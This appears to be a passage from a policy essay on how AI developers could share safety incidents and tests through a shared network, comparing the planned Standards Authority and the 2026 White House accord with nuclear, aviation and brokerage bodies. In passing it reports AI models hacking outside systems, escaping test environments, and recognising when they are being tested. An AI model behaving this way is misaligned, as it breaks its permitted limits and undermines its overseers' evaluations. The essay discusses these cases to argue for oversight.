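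The choice of leaders will affect how far outsiders trust the authority. People under discussion for chief executive, chair and similar posts included Condoleezza Rice, a former secretary of state, and Arati Prabhakar, who was President Biden's science adviser. Beth Barnes, who founded METR, and Paul Christiano, a board member of the OpenAI Foundation, were possible scientific advisers. The companies had not yet contacted some of the candidates. Barnes and Christiano know the subject as well as anyone, but METR is one of the evaluators that the authority might certify, and Christiano helps to oversee one of the companies it would judge. Few people have enough expertise and no such ties, so the authority would need firm rules about who sits out which decisions.

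Meta and many developers of open-weight models, which anyone can download, were not expected to be in the first round of assessments. The authority's standards could still apply to them later if their models became capable enough, and the authority would set that threshold. The three founders do not appear to have launched the authority by early December.

### The White House accord

On 29 September, two weeks after OpenAI confirmed the plan, President Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) lists the four layers of control the accord calls for. A company should monitor its models' abilities and alignment during training and use, and an internal team should check that the monitoring works. An outside auditor should then check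 it again, and an independent committee of the company's board should receive all the reports and see that faults are fixed. The signatories also agreed to meet regularly to set standards and best practices.

Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it creates no legal duties. *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026) notes that it leaves room for Congress to turn the four steps into law later. Amodei told reporters it was only "a start".

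Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, had opposed a new regulator. Several people told Semafor and Politico anonymously that he came up with the voluntary alternative, the accord, and circulated its first draft. The Next Web's *‘This is a start’: Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord* (2026), which summarises their accounts, adds that Microsoft and Amazon attended the lunch where the others agreed to the accord, but did not sign it. With the accord, American developers had three overlapping arrangements.

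| | Frontier Model Forum | White House accord | Planned Standards Authority |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Google, OpenAI | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Meta | Yes | Yes | Not expected in the first round |
| Amazon, Microsoft | Yes | No | Not among the founders |
| xAI | No | Yes | Not among the founders |
| Nvidia | No | Yes | Not among the founders |
| Chinese developers | No | No | Not among the founders |

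Only three companies are in all of them. If an xAI model broke out of a test, xAI would have no confidential channel under any existing arrangement to warn Amazon or Microsoft. A network could start with the three companies in the first row, which have the strongest public models, but it would miss any flaw that appeared first in another company's model.

In early October Trump appointed a task force, the Super Intelligence Force, to deal with the AI industry. The director of national intelligence and the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission lead it (Ruberry, 2026, *Trump unveils AI task force*). It began work in mid-October and told developers to report incidents (Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*).

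The accord originally had no deadlines, but the task force and the six companies agreed some at a meeting on 3 December. Stan (2026) reports in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that by the end of December each company should form an internal safety team, hire an outside auditor and announce a timetable for its technical controls. By the end of January 2027 it should have minimum standards for those controls. According to the White House statement quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, it should also "aim" to hold a meeting of its independent board committee by then.

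These deadlines are short, to the companies' credit, but the accord sets no date by which the auditors must finish. A company could hire an auditor on 31 December, wait two years for the first report and still have kept its promise. The accord also lets each company choose its own auditor, and six auditors working to six different standards would produce results that nobody could compare. The Standards Authority may eventually certify auditors, but by then the companies will already have hired theirs.

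A hospital that fails a cooperative group's audits can lose its place in shared trials. The accord can't penalize a company this way because it involves no shared work.

### The government's testers

The US government already tests frontier models through the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department. CAISI was previously called the US AI Safety Institute, and under that name it tested o1 with its British counterpart in 2024. It may have changed its name again, since Trump has ordered agencies to say "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". In October, *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026), a paper from the UK's AI Security Institute, referred to an American partner called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence.

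CAISI would be a natural host for a network. It doesn't sell models, it has tested rivals' products side by side, and it can work with intelligence agencies on dangers that companies should not discuss openly. But it cannot make a developer cooperate. An executive order in June 2026 invited developers to give the government early access to their most capable models for computer security tests. Tech Times' *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models* (2026) notes that the order gives the government no authority to approve or block a release.

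CAISI may also be too small. 李 reports that some of the people planning the Standards Authority doubted that CAISI had the resources to test increasingly complex models and wanted to add their own tests, but they had not settled how the two bodies would divide the work. One sensible division would leave CAISI the tests that need secret information, such as those involving biological weapons, and give the industry body the incident reports and the ordinary tests. If both ran the same tests, they could check each other's results, but developers would have to support two sets of testers in the weeks before a release.

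British testers are in a similar position. AISI said in October that it did not seek to impose requirements on developers and hoped to help them develop good practice that could later become formal standards. The following month, *Guardrails for growth* (2026), by Parliament's Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, listed gaps in British law, including the lack of independent checks on developers' safety claims, compulsory incident reporting, and legal powers to access models and to stop a dangerous system. Neither government could therefore do what the National Cancer Institute did when it investigated the headquarters of Bernard Fisher's group and removed its leader.

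### Four ways to run a network

Rivals have also built shared safety bodies in fields other than cancer research and stockbroking. After the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, American nuclear operators founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) to inspect each other's plants. In 1976 NASA began running the Aviation Safety Reporting System, which collects confidential reports of mistakes and near misses from pilots, air traffic controllers and other aviation staff.

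| | Children's Oncology Group | FINRA | INPO | Aviation Safety Reporting System |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who pays | Mainly the National Cancer Institute | Brokers, through fees | Nuclear operators, through dues | The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) |
| Who takes part | Hospitals that choose to join and meet its standards | Almost every firm that deals in shares with the public, by law | All US nuclear operators | Anyone in aviation who chooses to report |
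| What it can see | Trial data and patients' records | Firms' accounts, trades and messages | Plants, staff and records, on visits about every two years | Only what people report |
| Who learns the results | Everyone, once a trial ends | The public sees penalties; most inspection findings stay private | Operators; ratings stay confidential | Everyone, after NASA removes names |
| Penalties | Suspension or expulsion | Fines, suspension or a ban from the industry | Pressure from other operators and higher insurance costs | None |
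| Agency behind it | National Cancer Institute | SEC | Nuclear Regulatory Commission | FAA |
| A result or failure | The blinatumomab trial changed the treatment of leukaemia | It missed a $7 billion fraud despite warnings | It helped to force out the heads of a badly run company | More than two million reports |

The aviation system was set up after one airline's warning failed to reach others. In autumn 1974 a United Airlines crew misunderstood an approach to Dulles airport, near Washington, and narrowly missed a mountain. United warned its own pilots. Six weeks later a TWA crew made the same mistake on the same approach and hit the mountain, killing all 92 people on board. The FAA then set up a reporting scheme, but pilots did not want to confess to the agency that could take away their licences, so NASA took over collecting the reports. A pilot who reports an accidental violation within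 ten days can usually avoid a penalty, unless the violation involved a crime or an accident.

Voluntary error reporting by pilots is the closest model for sharing AI incidents. It is cheap, it does not require companies to show each other their models, and small developers could join from the first day. But because reporting is voluntary, nobody can tell from the number of reports how common a problem is. If reports of one kind of error double, pilots may be making it twice as often or may only have become more willing to admit it. A network would still need common tests to measure failure rates.

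INPO shows how much pressure companies can put on each other. For years it privately warned the owner of the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania about poor management, but the owner was able to disregard the advice until the Nuclear Regulatory Commission shut down the plant in March 1987. The commission had found that operators had been sleeping on duty. In January 1988 INPO's president sent the company's board a scathing letter, and the company's two top executives soon left.

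Nuclear operators in the 1980s also had a reason to police each other that AI developers only partly share. They expected that another serious accident anywhere would turn the public against every plant in the country. Most of them sold electricity in separate areas, so one company's bad grade did not win customers for another. A disaster with one AI company's model might bring harsh laws for all developers, but they compete directly, so a smaller, embarrassing incident could send that company's customers to the others.

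FINRA has the strongest powers in the table, but it still made a serious mistake. In the years before Allen Stanford's investment fraud collapsed in 2009, FINRA's predecessor received warnings from at least five sources about certificates sold by Stanford's brokerage firm. Investigators did not follow up the warnings properly, partly because they doubted their authority over certificates from a foreign bank. A similar doubt could easily arise with AI, for example if a network's rules covered released models and the warning concerned one that a company used only internally.

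A government agency with real authority backs each of the four. The SEC must approve FINRA's rules and can overturn its penalties. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission can close a plant regardless of INPO's assessment, and pilots value the aviation scheme's promise of leniency because the FAA could otherwise punish them. The planned Standards Authority borrows FINRA's structure without such an agency behind it. Austin's central objection to the plan, in *AI Governance Is Being Decided Now* (2026), is that FINRA works only because the SEC oversees it.

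### Why a developer might stay outside

A network has to make membership worth more than it costs. Suppose five developers each have a collection of attacks. Each collection would cost $2 million to prepare for sharing and would save each of the other four developers $1 million. If everyone shares, each developer gains $4 million and spends $2 million. But each could do better by using the others' attacks without sharing its own. The network can prevent this by giving attacks only to companies that contribute. A developer that refuses to share would then save $2 million but lose $4 million.

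The rule works less well for the developer with the most robust model, because few of the other developers' attacks would break it. If the other four collections are worth only $250,000 each to this developer, it would spend $2 million to gain $1 million, so it would stay out. Its absence would be the network's biggest loss, because attacks that break its model often work on the other models.

AI developers would also need some reward for joining, comparable to the new drugs that draw hospitals into cooperative groups. In the nuclear industry, the operators' mutual insurer considers INPO's ratings when it sets premiums. Insurers that cover damage by AI agents could likewise charge less to developers that share incidents and take common tests. Government departments could prefer to buy from members, and so could banks and hospitals, which have good reason to fear an agent that breaks into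 other people's systems. Intelligence agencies could brief members first about groups trying to steal models.

Customers could also take a company's absence as a sign that its models would do badly. Suppose four developers know how their models would do on a common test, but customers don't. The best one publishes its result. Customers then assume the other three are worse than average, so the second-best has a reason to publish too, and then the third. Economists call this unravelling, and in theory it leaves only the worst company silent. It depends on customers noticing who is missing and caring about the test results. Many people choose a model for its price or programming ability, so the process could easily stop after the first company or two.

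### Why a member might hide a result

A company that has joined may still keep its worst news to itself. Suppose reporting an incident would cost a developer an amount C in lost sales and delay. If it hides the incident, there is a probability q that outsiders find out anyway, in which case it loses C and also suffers a penalty P for hiding it. Hiding is cheaper on average as long as q(C + P) is less than C. To make honesty pay, the penalty must therefore be larger than

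C(1 − q) / q

If reporting an incident would cost a developer $50 million, the penalty for hiding it has to exceed $200 million when the chance of discovery is 20%, but only $12.5 million when the chance is 80%. Expulsion from the imaginary network above would cost the developer $2 million, the net value of its membership. That would deter it from hiding the incident only if the chance of discovery were above 96%.

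A voluntary network can't impose a $200 million fine, so it would do better to make hidden incidents more likely to be discovered. Embedded assessors would help because they may come across an incident in a company's records, and so would requiring shared suppliers such as Irregular to warn all their customers. A company also has less to gain from silence if it expects its own staff to speak up. On the day of the accord, according to Basu, The New York Times reported that OpenAI executives had brushed aside internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. Companies planning to sell shares to the public, as Anthropic was, also risk lawsuits from investors if they conceal a serious problem.

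The network can also make reporting less damaging to companies, as the aviation system does. If every member published its incident counts on the same day each quarter, no company would be alone in the headlines. Confidential reports to other members would do even less damage, and the network could publish the details once the affected companies had fixed the fault. OpenAI's experience in July suggests that the first company to disclose may even gain some credit, but companies would be unwise to count on this, since reporters will lose interest in disclosures if they become routine.

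Delay is harder to deal with than secrecy. A developer that finds a dangerous result two weeks before a release can decide that the test needs repeating, and the model is on sale by the time the repeat is finished. A testing network could make such delay more difficult by sending results to the host and the developer at the same time, much as a cooperative group sends interim results to its data monitoring committee. The developer could still release the model, but it could not later claim to have been unaware of the result.

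### Developers who fear exclusion

Days before OpenAI confirmed the plan for a standards body, Aidan Gomez, head of the Canadian developer Cohere, accused the leading American companies of forming a "cartel" under the guise of safety. Gomez accepted that AI needs guardrails but objected to who would write them, according to The Straits Times. 李 reports that people in the industry also worried the Standards Authority might keep out competitors, especially open-weight developers.

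They have good reason to worry, even if the founders mean well. A company that offers its model only through its own servers can watch what customers do and block dangerous requests. Once people have downloaded an open-weight model, its developer can do neither. If three companies that mainly sell access to closed models write a standard that requires monitoring of users, every open-weight model will fail it, however safe the model is. Cost is also a concern, because a $5 million test that is trivial for Google might take up a large part of a small company's research budget.

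Some stricter treatment of open-weight models would be fair. A developer can switch off a closed model when somebody finds a serious flaw, but nobody can recall an open one after thousands of people have copied it. The British committee lists the lack of stronger safeguards for such irreversible releases among the gaps in the law. A standard could account for this by testing what a model can do after an attacker has removed its safeguards, and setting the same limit for open and closed models wherever attackers could realistically remove those safeguards.

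The network could also send general warnings to everyone for free and reserve working attacks and detailed test data for contributors, which would preserve most of the reward for joining. If developers discover that agents are escaping from a common type of test environment, for example, every company that uses it should be told, including Cohere, Mistral and the Chinese developers. Fees could rise with a company's revenue. Hassabis's original proposal put open-source representatives on the board, and the founders could show good faith by keeping them. FINRA goes further and gives representatives of the public more board seats than the industry.

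### How far can the industry police itself?

Defenders of self-regulation have a reasonable case. Hassabis argued that funding would have to come mostly from industry to attract the best technical staff and pay for large-scale testing, and governments struggle to match the salaries and computing power of frontier developers. Companies can also move faster. The accord's first deadline came about three months after its six signatories signed it. When models have learned to recognise a test, an industry body can change it within weeks, while a legislature may need years to amend a law.

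Critics doubt that companies will use this freedom against their own interests. According to Stan, Bill Gates said in September that self-regulation was not enough for AI, and Nick Clegg, a former Meta executive, also criticised it. A person who had worked with the Frontier Model Forum told The Information that companies and politicians sometimes create a new organisation mainly to answer public concern. Austin objects that a few executives and officials are settling these questions in private, and cites a poll in which 86% of Americans supported independent safety standards even if they slowed AI down.

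Government supervision also carries political risks at the moment. Austin notes that Trump has threatened to use criminal and regulatory powers against companies that try to slow development. The Federal Trade Commission is investigating several of the accord's signatories, and its chairman helps lead the task force that deals with them. A network under this supervision might easily punish a company for hiding an incident but find it very hard to advise delaying a model. An agency with a fixed legal duty and its own budget would be less exposed to a president's wishes, though the brain tumour consortium's experience suggests that no publicly funded body is entirely safe.

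An industry body is probably best suited to writing tests, circulating warnings and training auditors, because its members know the models and gain from doing these things well. It is much less suited to stopping a release. If the Standards Authority found a founding company's new model too dangerous to sell, it would be asking one of the three companies that pay its staff to give up possibly billions of dollars. The decision to stop a release belongs with a public authority that does not depend on the company.

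Congress had three bills before it in December that would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026, *The strongest AI bills yet*). Two of them, the MONITOR Act and the FRONTIER Act, would rely on independent organisations to do the testing, so an industry network could supply the common tests. The MONITOR Act would also require approval before each release, which Hashim thinks would in effect make the Trump administration's current approach official. That view suggests the administration's voluntary reviews already carry more weight than the June order gave them.

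The third bill, the SAFE AI Act, is unrelated to the proposed findings exchange of the same name. It would place government evaluators inside the companies and let CAISI limit how fast a developer's models improve. Hashim considers it the strongest of the three, and it was the only one with support from both parties, though only one Republican supported it. The Commerce Secretary's power to order an emergency halt would take effect almost at once, but most of the other provisions would take 18 months to come into force. Even if Congress passed the bill in January 2027, a testing network that opened that month would operate until mid-2028 without most of the legal support that FINRA and INPO have had from the start.
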